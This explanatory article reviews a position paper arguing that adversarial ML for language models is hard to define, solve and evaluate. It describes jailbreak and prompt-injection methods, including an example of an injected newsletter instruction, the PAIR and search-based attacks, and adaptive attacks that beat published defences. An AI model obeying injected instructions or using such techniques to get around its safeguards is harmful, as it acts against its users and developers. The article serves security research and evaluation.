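# "Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate": the position paper by Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr

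## What the paper argues and what it proposes

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how models fail when someone is trying to make them fail, and how to prevent it. The field began with spam filters and image classifiers, but in recent years researchers have shifted most of their attention to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that language models pose problems that are less clearly defined than the old ones, harder to solve and harder to evaluate, and that another ten years of work may yield little. This is a position paper, so it defends a view and reports no new experiments. Two of its four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, have spent years breaking other people's defences for image classifiers, and the argument relies heavily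 on the history of that research.

### The older problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Take a photograph x to which a classifier gives the correct label y, say "cat". By the definition that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, use, an altered image x′ is an adversarial example if it lies close to x and the classifier no longer answers y. To find one, an attacker works with the classifier's loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's answer moves away from the correct label. The attacker's task is then:

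maximise L(x′, y) over all x′ for which |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 at every pixel value i

The limit of 8/255 is a convention. Image files store the brightness of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software rescales this to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 means eight steps on the original scale. A pixel with a value of 100 may move only between 92 and 108. Researchers call this an ℓp-bounded perturbation: a change to an input whose size, by a fixed mathematical measure, stays under a set limit. (ℓp is a family of such measures. The one used here, ℓ∞, looks only at the largest change to any single value.)

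The gradient of the loss shows, for all pixel values at once, whether raising or lowering each one would increase the loss. The standard attack moves each value a small step in that direction, returns any value that has crossed the limit to the limit, and repeats. With a step of 3 and a gradient that keeps pointing upward, the pixel in the example goes from 100 to 103 to 106 to 109, then back to the limit of 108.

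Very little in this set-up is subjective. The attacker succeeds if the label changes. The threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, fits on one line: cause a wrong label, with full knowledge of the network, by changing each pixel by no more than eight steps. The score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Real attackers do not respect the limit, but Rando and colleagues call robustness within it necessary but not sufficient for security, since a model that fails against tiny changes is unlikely to withstand larger ones.

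Defences kept failing anyway, in large part because measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure. An attack reveals only the failures it finds, so a weak attack makes a bad defence look good. Static attack sets, which reuse a fixed list of old attacks on new defences, are weak in this way. The accepted remedy is the adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat a particular defence using knowledge of how it works. By Tramèr and colleagues' count, the share of new defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

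They then took thirteen recent defences from the three leading machine-learning conferences and broke every one using only well-known tools. Many researchers had tested their defence with an adaptive attack designed for an earlier one, without reworking it. Others had maximised a loss that was a poor measure of the attack's success, so even a perfect search would have missed the adversarial examples. One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then change the output abruptly, so the attacker has no useful gradient to follow, but the adversarial examples still exist.

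Carlini describes a cruder case in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. With one defence, published at a top computer security conference, following the gradient oddly made the model more accurate. Carlini changed one character of code to reverse the attack's direction, and the model's accuracy, about 92% on ordinary images, fell to 5% under attack.

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) worried that the thirteen defences had failed in much the same way as their predecessors, even though the papers argued at length that they had avoided that known mistake. Carlini gave three reasons: proper evaluation is difficult, qualified reviewers are scarce when each big conference receives between fifty and a hundred defences, and someone who has spent six months building a defence gains nothing by breaking it, because nobody publishes the negative result.

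RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks progress on this problem. It runs four standard attacks on each submitted model and also accepts stronger attack results from outside evaluators. It excludes defences that behave randomly, have no usable gradients or run their own optimisation loop, because these tend to obstruct attackers without making the model more robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the leaderboard's entries in July 2026. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best model under the 8/255 limit correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under attack. The average across all 98 entries is 53.44% under attack, and none is newer than 2024.

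The paper's description of this problem as "largely unsolved" holds up. On tiny images with ten possible labels, the best published model still gets about one in four wrong when an attacker can change each pixel's brightness by up to eight levels. An ordinary undefended classifier gets almost none right on the same test, so there has been progress, but it has been slow and has taken a lot of work. Willison (2024) quotes Carlini's estimate, made before the position paper, that over 9,000 papers in ten years had produced very limited progress on "this one small problem".

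### Three claims and seven difficulties

Rando and colleagues divide their case into three claims, that the new problems are harder to define, to solve and to evaluate, and divide these again into seven difficulties. They apply them to six areas of research:

- jailbreaks, inputs by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse;
- prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material a model reads, so that it acts against its user;
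- poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training data;
- fine-tuning resistance, the attempt to build models that nobody can retrain for harmful ends;
- membership inference, which means working out whether a given text was in a model's training data;
- unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model.

The paper argues that adversarial problems have become harder to define. Whether an attack has succeeded is more a matter of judgement for a language model than for a classifier, which has one task and a list of right answers, because a language model produces free text and its developer wants it to be helpful, honest and harmless. It is also hard to define what the attacker is allowed to do. Attacks on image classifiers had a limit on pixel changes because the altered image had to stay close to the original. Swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog would not count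 as an attack. There is no similar natural limit on the input to a language model, since instructions for a weapon are unwelcome whatever the user typed.

Researchers also now take seriously attacks in which the attacker retrains the model. Allowing this against an image classifier would have made the attack trivial, since the attacker could simply train it to be inaccurate. With a language model, the attacker may want dangerous information and accept general damage to the model in order to get it. Some other attacks reveal no new weakness, such as asking a model to repeat harmful text that the user has supplied, but the field has no agreed rule for excluding them. The third difficulty in defining the problems concerns data. Membership inference and unlearning both assume that one can tell what was in the training set. But developers now train on much of the internet, where the same passage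 can appear many times, and they rarely disclose what they used.

**Solving.** Pixel values can be changed by tiny amounts, but words are discrete, so gradients guide attacks on text poorly. There are also too many possible texts to search them all. Harmfulness has no formula, so automated attacks optimize a substitute, such as the probability that the model begins its reply with a phrase of agreement. Rando and colleagues judged in early 2025 that human attackers still found worse failures than any algorithm.

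The paper contrasts language models with image classifiers rather too sharply. It says that automated attacks on classifiers consistently found the worst case, but five years earlier Tramèr, Carlini and their co-authors had concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and must be carefully tuned to each defence. Gradients were useful only once a person had chosen a sound loss to maximise. Attacks on language models still need that person, and gradients help much less. This is a real loss, but a smaller one than going from full automation to none.

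Defenders lose more without a limit on the attacker, because the two best-founded defences for classifiers both depend on one. Adversarial training generates the worst permitted images and trains the model to label them correctly. Certified defences prove that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. Without a limit, there is no worst permitted input to train on and no defined set of changes for a proof to cover. Defenders can still train on known attacks, train against disturbances to the model's internal activity, put filters around the model, or randomly change the input, but none of these gives a calculable level of security.

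**Evaluating.** Researchers usually use an LLM judge to decide which outputs count as harmful, but the judge is itself a language model with its own weaknesses. They must also check that a defence has left the model useful, since a model can avoid every harmful output by refusing every request. No single test set measures how much usefulness a defence has removed across everything people use such a model for.

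The last of the seven difficulties is reproducing results. Companies change their models without notice and wrap them in filters that outsiders cannot see, so two teams that think they are testing the same system may not be. Incomplete reporting adds to the problem. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a survey of pitfalls in security research on language models, found that 73.6% of the papers it covered left some ambiguity about which model they had used, for example by omitting the version. Results on open models can be unreliable too. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which introduces a shared software toolbox for attacks and defences, reports an increase of up to 28% in measured attack success just from fixing bugs in existing tools, such as errors in the template that formats a conversation. Careful reporting and better code would fix a fair part of these problems, though they would not resolve the lack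 of a definition of harm.

The authors put their verdicts in a table of six areas by seven difficulties, and tick 33 of the 42 cells. Poisoning gets all seven ticks and membership inference only three. Read by difficulty, the table comes out as follows:

| Difficulty | Areas ticked, of six | Areas not ticked |
|---|---|---|
| Defining success | 6 | none |
| Bounding attacks | 5 | membership inference |
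| Delimiting data | 3 | jailbreaks, prompt injection, fine-tuning resistance |
| Searching for attacks | 5 | membership inference |
| Building principled defences | 5 | membership inference |
| Measuring harm and utility | 5 | membership inference |
| Reproducing results | 4 | fine-tuning resistance, unlearning |

The 33 ticks are judgements by Rando et al., and they are not independent. By the paper's own reasoning, for example, principled defences are out of reach because success has no definition and attacks have no bound. Some cells are also debatable. Rando et al. tick reproducibility for poisoning, stressing that nobody can afford to retrain a large model just for comparison, but they make nearly the same complaint about unlearning and leave that cell empty. The first two rows matter most, because an agreed definition of success and a sensible bound on the attacker in one of these areas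 would probably remove many of the other ticks.

### The remedy, and the objection that the field has finally found the right problem

The authors' proposal takes up only two paragraphs. They see two good reasons to do this research: finding security holes in real systems and advancing scientific understanding. They want each paper to state its reason and reviewers to judge it on that basis. A security paper can be valuable even if its terms are vague. Showing that people can manipulate a deployed model into clearly dangerous behaviour is useful even if nobody can quantify the harm. For scientific work, they recommend well-defined sub-problems, meaning narrow research tasks with a stated goal, a bounded attacker and an objective measure of success, as the pixel problem was for images.

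Carlini made a similar request in 2020, complaining that reviewers accepted only defences that claimed to work under every threat model, and that practically all such claims were false. Carlini thought modest results under a restricted threat model were more promising, but said conferences kept rejecting them.

An obvious objection is that the field has already tried this. The pixel problem had every property that Rando and colleagues ask for, yet it remains unsolved after thousands of papers. They acknowledge this, but reply that a field that can't make progress on carefully scoped problems has little hope of solving vague ones. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that success on the narrow problem would carry over to the broad one.

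A better argument for the remedy is that the pixel problem was defined well enough for researchers to learn that they hadn't solved it, and how much accuracy their partial solutions lost. Because each defence came with a stated limit on the attacker and a numerical score, Tramèr and colleagues could test it on its own terms and show that thirteen published claims were wrong, and by how much. Bunzel could calculate how much ordinary accuracy each of 186 robust models had given up, which their inventors had rarely reported. On this measure, the average model for CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 limit is 12 percentage points below the best undefended one, and the most robust is 5.9 points below.

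One fundamental objection that the paper considers is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from a toy academic problem to real security. On this view, everyone knew that the pixel limit was a simplification. Researchers could have defined similarly simplified problems for language models, such as jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length opening or to small edits of a sentence, but they have mostly chosen to study realistic attackers.

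Rando and colleagues concede much of this, but reply that tackling the entire space of attacks without rigour is neither scientific nor likely to be productive. The concession may even help their case. If the difficulty comes from a choice, researchers can choose differently for part of their work, and the proposed remedy requires no more than that. A paper that reports a security hole can reasonably focus on real attackers, but testing against them is a poor way to judge whether this year's defence is better than last year's.

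The harder question, and the one the paper develops least, is whether good sub-problems exist. Rando et al. write that a standard toy problem for prompt injection is inherently difficult to create, because nearly any text an attacker controls can carry an attack. Apart from the two restricted jailbreaks, which they mention in passing, they give no worked example of a sub-problem for any of the six areas.

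### Companions, versions and the new title

The argument grew out of Rando's earlier complaint about jailbreak research. In "Do not write that jailbreak paper", a post on the ICLR Blogposts site, Rando compares such research to ImageNet, the image-recognition contest in which teams competed for small gains on a fixed test. Rando thinks too many papers take a well-known weakness, such as role-play, and report that a variant raises the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed) by another 5%. Rando would rather see attacks that expose a new kind of weakness, ideally in a system whose makers claim it is robust, or work on new settings such as agents.

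The post also records colleagues' objections. Some said that people are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so reviewers should share the task. Rando agrees but still thinks a little self-examination helps. Others defended incremental papers because they draw in newcomers and build common knowledge. Rando largely accepts this but adds that the newcomers might do more good on more promising problems. A third group argued that systems are becoming more robust. Rando answers that the worst case remains unsolved.

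Another group of researchers wrote a position paper on the same problem at about the same time, with a somewhat different diagnosis. They argue that attacks on language models confuse whether a model has the right aims with whether it keeps to them under pressure, so tests of the second inherit all the difficulty of measuring the first. They also blame a preference for spectacular attacks on commercial systems over work on open ones whose results can be compared. They propose studying one kind of harm at a time, using open models, and keeping shared leaderboards, which is more practical than what Rando and colleagues propose. A third position paper, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), splits safety testing into three stages and looks for common faults in each. No published reply seems to contest Rando and colleagues' paper directly, and it has no public reviews, so the best-known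 objections are still the ones they gathered themselves.

The paper first appeared as a preprint in February 2025, when Rando, Zhang and Tramèr were at ETH Zurich and Carlini was at Google DeepMind. Rando and colleagues shortened it for a security workshop that year, moving the six case studies and the full discussion of objections into appendices and dropping the closing sentence about attempts on the entire space of attacks. In 2026 it appeared at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, under a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. By then Rando and Carlini had moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is one of the developers whose systems the field attacks.

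The abstract changed much less than the title. In the 2025 version, Rando et al. warned that another decade of work "may fail to produce" meaningful progress, and in 2026 they changed this to "may be failing to produce". The new wording describes the present instead of predicting the future, but it is still hedged, while the title is not.

The paper's current title claims more than its argument supports. The authors accept that newer models may well be harder to attack in typical attempts. They are concerned with worst-case robustness, how a system holds up against the strongest possible attacker, and even there they write that the field has "barely improved" it, which still falls short of claiming no progress. And if evaluations are as unreliable as the paper maintains, they cannot show whether defences are improving or standing still. The old title, "Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting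 Harder to Solve and to Evaluate", was closer to what the authors had argued.

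## Jailbreaks and the lack of an agreed definition of success

To score a jailbreak, a researcher has to decide whether the model's output was harmful, but harm has no formal definition. Laws and norms differ from place to place. AdvBench, a widely used list of supposedly harmful requests, includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some jurisdictions. Beyer and colleagues, in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, therefore propose measuring how hard it is to push a model away from the behaviour its developer intended, rather than measuring harmlessness. They would use only requests that nearly every developer forbids. This is easier to define, but a successful attack then means a breach of company policy, whether or not anyone could do damage with the output.

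Limiting the attacker is no easier, because the model must refuse to give weapon instructions whatever the user types. Rando and colleagues list attacks that use role-play, social engineering, gibberish, very long inputs and random alterations, as well as attacks that retrain the model or delete parts of it. They see no equivalent of the pixel problem, a narrow task on which researchers could compare all these attacks.

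### Who decides that an attack has worked

In early studies, researchers searched the model's reply for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as a success if they found none. Most researchers now use an LLM judge instead. Rando and colleagues find three faults with this approach.

Automated judges are less accurate than people, though people aren't a reliable standard either, since a non-expert can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Many set-ups still count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even if the reply is harmless. Automated judges can also be attacked. Another problem is that a defence can resemble the judge that grades it.

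To illustrate this last fault with invented numbers, suppose an undefended model gives 40 harmful replies to 100 attacks, and the judge recognises 30 of them. The measured attack success rate is 30%, while the true rate is 40%. The developer then adds a filter that runs the same judge on every reply and blocks whatever it flags. The filter removes exactly the 30 replies the judge would have counted, so the measured rate falls to zero, but ten harmful replies still reach the user. The filter helps, but it gets the same score as a perfect defence would, and an attacker who aims for the kind of reply the judge misses can push the true rate back up.

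Beyer and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters by giving 5,269,564 model replies to two popular judges. The resulting attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. The gap varied even among four models derived from the same original, so switching judges can change which of two defences looks better, which a constant gap would not do.

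Repeated attempts make a judge more likely to record a false success. Some attacks send one carefully prepared prompt, while others send hundreds and stop at the first success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it has a 63% chance of recording at least one false success over 100 independent tries at one request, even if every reply is harmless. Beyer and colleagues want papers to distinguish between the two kinds of attack and to correct for these false successes.

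They also found that measured success rates were noisy. With 150 test requests and 75 successes, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 42% to 58%, and some papers have used as few as 40 requests. When they ran one standard attack on one version of Meta's Llama model, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across set-ups that a researcher might reasonably choose, and was 47% without the system message (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). Many published improvements are smaller than these differences.

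Rando et al. recommend reporting results from several judges, checking about a hundred replies by hand and comparing attacks that use equal resources. They also give arguments for continuing with current practice: language is ambiguous, judges keep improving, and image generation advanced quickly despite constant criticism of its metrics. The comparison with image generation is weak for security, because an attacker can exploit whatever the metric misses.

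### Jailbreaking a model into doing arithmetic

Zhang and Tramèr, who co-wrote the position paper, also helped build a test that doesn't require judging harm. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse questions with known answers, then jailbroke the models and graded their responses. The test included 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and 1,000 school mathematics problems.

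They produced the refusals in three ways. They told the model in its system prompt to avoid the subject, or they trained it to refuse. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, they reworded the math problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, so that its existing safety training would make it refuse. Because odd wording alone might make a model worse at math, they also rewrote each problem to be about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model still solved in that form.

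The quantity they measured is the share of the model's ordinary accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

jailbreak tax = (ordinary accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / ordinary accuracy

Accuracy when jailbroken counts only the replies in which the model did not refuse. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 45% when jailbroken, its jailbreak tax is 50%.

Across eight attacks, the jailbreak tax (the loss of accuracy in a jailbroken model's answers) ranged from almost nothing to 92%. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies, had one of the highest taxes. Filling the prompt with many examples of a compliant assistant reduced accuracy only slightly. On the reworded problems, PAIR and a related attack got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between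 how often an attack works and how much it reduces accuracy, and the tax was no lower for larger models.

So an attack can have a success rate close to 100% even if most of its output is wrong. This test is the best available example of the remedy that Rando and colleagues recommend, because mathematical answers are easy to check. Unlike the pixel problem, though, it places no bounds on the attacker, and it compares attacks rather than defences. Mathematics is also only a stand-in for harmful tasks, and a jailbreak that ruins multi-step reasoning might leave a memorised recipe intact. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training, which would allow the same comparison on harmful tasks.

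### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026 a disagreement over what counts as a serious jailbreak took a commercial model off the market for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. It released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Mythos, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners.

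*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable or Mythos. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

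The government's reasoning is hard to reconstruct. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government did not publish it. Anthropic said the letter cited national security and gave no specifics.

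The trigger was a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. There is a reasonable case for alarm. Anthropic itself rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting such flaws, and Fable is the same model with safeguards. If researchers could bypass those safeguards for a small task within days of release, officials had grounds to doubt that they would hold for a large one.

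Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Government and private testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic also said that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant, so recalling models over narrow bypasses would halt new releases across the industry.

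Later that month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported a retest in which three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that Fable blocked as a precaution.

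The two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the attack succeeded. The Amazon researchers succeeded if success means getting the model to do what its safeguards were built to stop, but on Anthropic's evidence they didn't if it means giving an attacker an ability that was not otherwise available. Anthropic's position is a little awkward because its first statement mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the exploit, and it later classed exploit development as high-risk when it listed what Fable's safeguards should block.

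On 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy officials about jailbreaks, and that Anthropic and the government were also discussing a policy framework for future cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. This followed an agreement that, according to CyberScoop, involved new guardrails and classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and replies).

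Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It adds that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agree that both the old and new safeguards are extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers one technique that Anthropic already had, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would do against an attacker who knows about it and designs around it.

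### A severity scale

Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks, and in July published a draft for attacks related to hacking. The draft from Anthropic replaces the yes-or-no question with a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors score four things and add them up:

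- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponisation: how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn of it.

Assessors may raise the final level if they think the sum is too low for the danger, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational, however broad or easy it is. The Amazon technique would presumably get this rating, based on the retest results.

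Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This measure is better than counting policy breaches for deciding how urgently to respond, but it is poorly suited to research because the baseline moves. A jailbreak of Fable becomes less severe when a rival releases a stronger model, even if Fable's safeguards stay the same, so researchers could not conclude from falling scores that defences had improved. Assessing capability gain also takes expert judgement, and the developer has an interest in the result. Gleave and co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute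 the severity of their findings and decide alone when to fix them. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of those companies.

By the end of the year there was still no agreed standard for what counts as a successful jailbreak. In August the White House announced its own framework for evaluating advanced models but chose not to release it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a jailbreak rating modelled on the standard scale for software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

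### Is the problem easier than it looks?

Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a language model only has to avoid ever explaining how to build a bomb, while an image classifier must still recognise guacamole and never mistake a cat for it. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions. They are also wary of newer defences that look for signs of harmful output in the model's internal activity, since later attacks defeated similar detectors for adversarial images.

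The Fable case adds a more basic difficulty, because few outputs are unacceptable in every context. Defenders look for vulnerabilities in their own code every day, and Anthropic says the difference between much of this work and crime is who does it and with what authorisation. A classifier with access only to the conversation has little evidence of either. Anthropic responded with a wide safety margin, which blocks many requests that are probably harmless. The objection may hold for a few outputs, such as ransomware, but not for much of what developers want to restrict.

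A more practical objection is that layers of imperfect safeguards may be enough. Fable's safeguards include safety training, classifiers, access controls and monitoring. Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days to study successful attacks, and it aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems, including Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers, protect users. But they argue that complexity and secrecy prevent the rigorous adaptive testing that exposed bad defences for image classifiers.

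The objection is fairly strong as an argument about risk, because raising the cost of an attack protects people even if the most determined attacker eventually gets through. Outsiders can also measure that cost. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and ranked their safeguards by security (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

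The effort needed to find a jailbreak is a closer measure of worst-case robustness than a success rate, since testers keep looking for a break that works reliably. But it has the same weakness as robust accuracy for images. Finding a break with little effort proves that a model is weak, while failing to find one shows only that these testers did not manage it with this budget. Similarly, the thousands of hours spent on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak make an easy one unlikely, but Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

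The last objection is that newer models are already harder to break. Rando and colleagues allow that this may be true of typical attempts, which are what most recent figures measure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that one attempt breaks a model. In November 2026 that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on requests about chemical weapons, and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) likewise tests whether models still refuse when common techniques are used against them.

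These low rates matter for casual attackers, but a persistent attacker has more chances to succeed. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance of success on each would give about a 76% chance of at least one success in a hundred tries. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may ban the account long before the hundredth, so the true figure could be much lower. It could also be higher if the attacker learns from each failure. A single-attempt rate is not enough to determine which.

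Changes to the systems also make comparisons over time harder. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, it had the same name but a different classifier from the one Amazon's researchers had got past. When this classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so a tester who overlooks the notice may grade the wrong model. Anthropic announced these changes, but if a company changes its filters without saying so, outsiders can't reliably tell whether a lower break rate in the next test comes from a more robust model or from a patch for the attacks used in the last test.

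## Prompt injection and the search for strong attacks

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise their email. One message is a newsletter whose author added a line telling any AI that reads it to send a greeting to a certain address. If the assistant sends the greeting, the author has carried out a prompt injection. The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the newsletter as one stretch of text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data.

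If a prompt injection tells an agent to email a greeting, researchers can check the sent folder to see whether it worked, without judging whether the result was harmful. Rando and colleagues accept that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear and its success measurable, so it is odd that their table also lists "defining success" as a difficulty for prompt injection. The other difficulties they describe are more convincing. Attackers can insert anything into any text the agent might read. When a task takes many steps, researchers often can't see the intermediate outputs they would need to improve an attack. A fair test also needs a realistic agent with working email, files and accounts, which is expensive to build.

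### AgentDojo

The best-known attempt to build such a test is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024), which Zhang and Tramèr co-wrote. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the wrong account. It pairs every task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which makes 629 tests, including 240 in the office workspace from 40 tasks and six goals. By 2026 it had over 900 tests, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

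In each test the attacker's text sits somewhere an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as an email or a web page. When the agent has finished, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts to see what changed. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided LLM judges because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge as well. They report three numbers:

- benign utility: the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking;
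- utility under attack: the share of tests in which it completes the user's task without any harmful side effects;
- targeted attack success rate: the share of tests in which the attacker's goal is met.

The two utility scores show how much a defence reduces the agent's usefulness. One early defence, a filter that stopped the agent whenever it detected an injection, raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks.

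Rando and colleagues cite AgentDojo as one of the more rigorous set-ups, but note that new tasks take a lot of work to add and that the environments are simulated. Another weakness is that its built-in attacks aren't tailored to any particular defence. Debenedetti and colleagues knew this and designed AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive attacks, but many researchers ran only the built-in ones. The tasks are also rather simple. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which *StepGuard* (2026) describes, has longer tasks and includes third-party instructions that the agent ought to follow, so an agent can't pass by ignoring every instruction it finds in a document.

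### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences of language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection, choosing a method for each that they thought likely to beat it. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the papers introducing most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. Carlini and Tramèr, who were both on the team, had done the same to thirteen image defences in 2020.

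The twelve defences fall into four families. Three defences change the prompt, for instance by marking which text is trusted (Spotlighting) or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material (Prompt Sandwiching). Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four add a separate detector. The last two rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions.

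Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. The first follows gradients, as in attacks on images, but they found it unreliable for text. The second is a language model that they trained by reinforcement learning to write better attacks. The third is an evolutionary search in which one language model rewrites the most promising attempts and another grades them. The fourth is a group of more than 500 people who took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and together beat every challenge.

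The stronger attacks often raised the measured success rate sharply. MetaSecAlign, a model that Meta trained to resist injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's own attacks, and the search attack raised it to 96%. Data Sentinel, one of the secret-knowledge defences, had a reported miss rate near zero, but the reinforcement-learning attacker could make the protected model do a different task from the one its user had set, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Against Circuit Breakers, a defence trained to stop jailbreaks, the attack success rate was 100%.

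These figures come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the twelve defences. But for eight set-ups Nasr and colleagues also published results on the same AgentDojo tests with the same underlying model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of AgentDojo's fixed attack | Success of adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
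| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

MELON and PIGuard both look perfect against the fixed attack. PIGuard held up best against the search, but it roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. The fixed attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, while the search succeeded in 75% of tests. Anyone testing a new defence on GPT-5 Mini with the fixed attack would therefore have measured perfect security with or without the defence.

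Nasr and colleagues draw four lessons. Small, fixed sets of attacks are misleading. Automated attacks are useful but unreliable, so a robust defence must survive them, but surviving them doesn't prove it robust. Human attackers still find weaknesses that automated attacks miss. Models that grade other models' outputs can be fooled, so the team checked its successful attacks by hand. Even AgentDojo's code-based checks were sometimes wrong in the contest, and human judges had to settle appeals.

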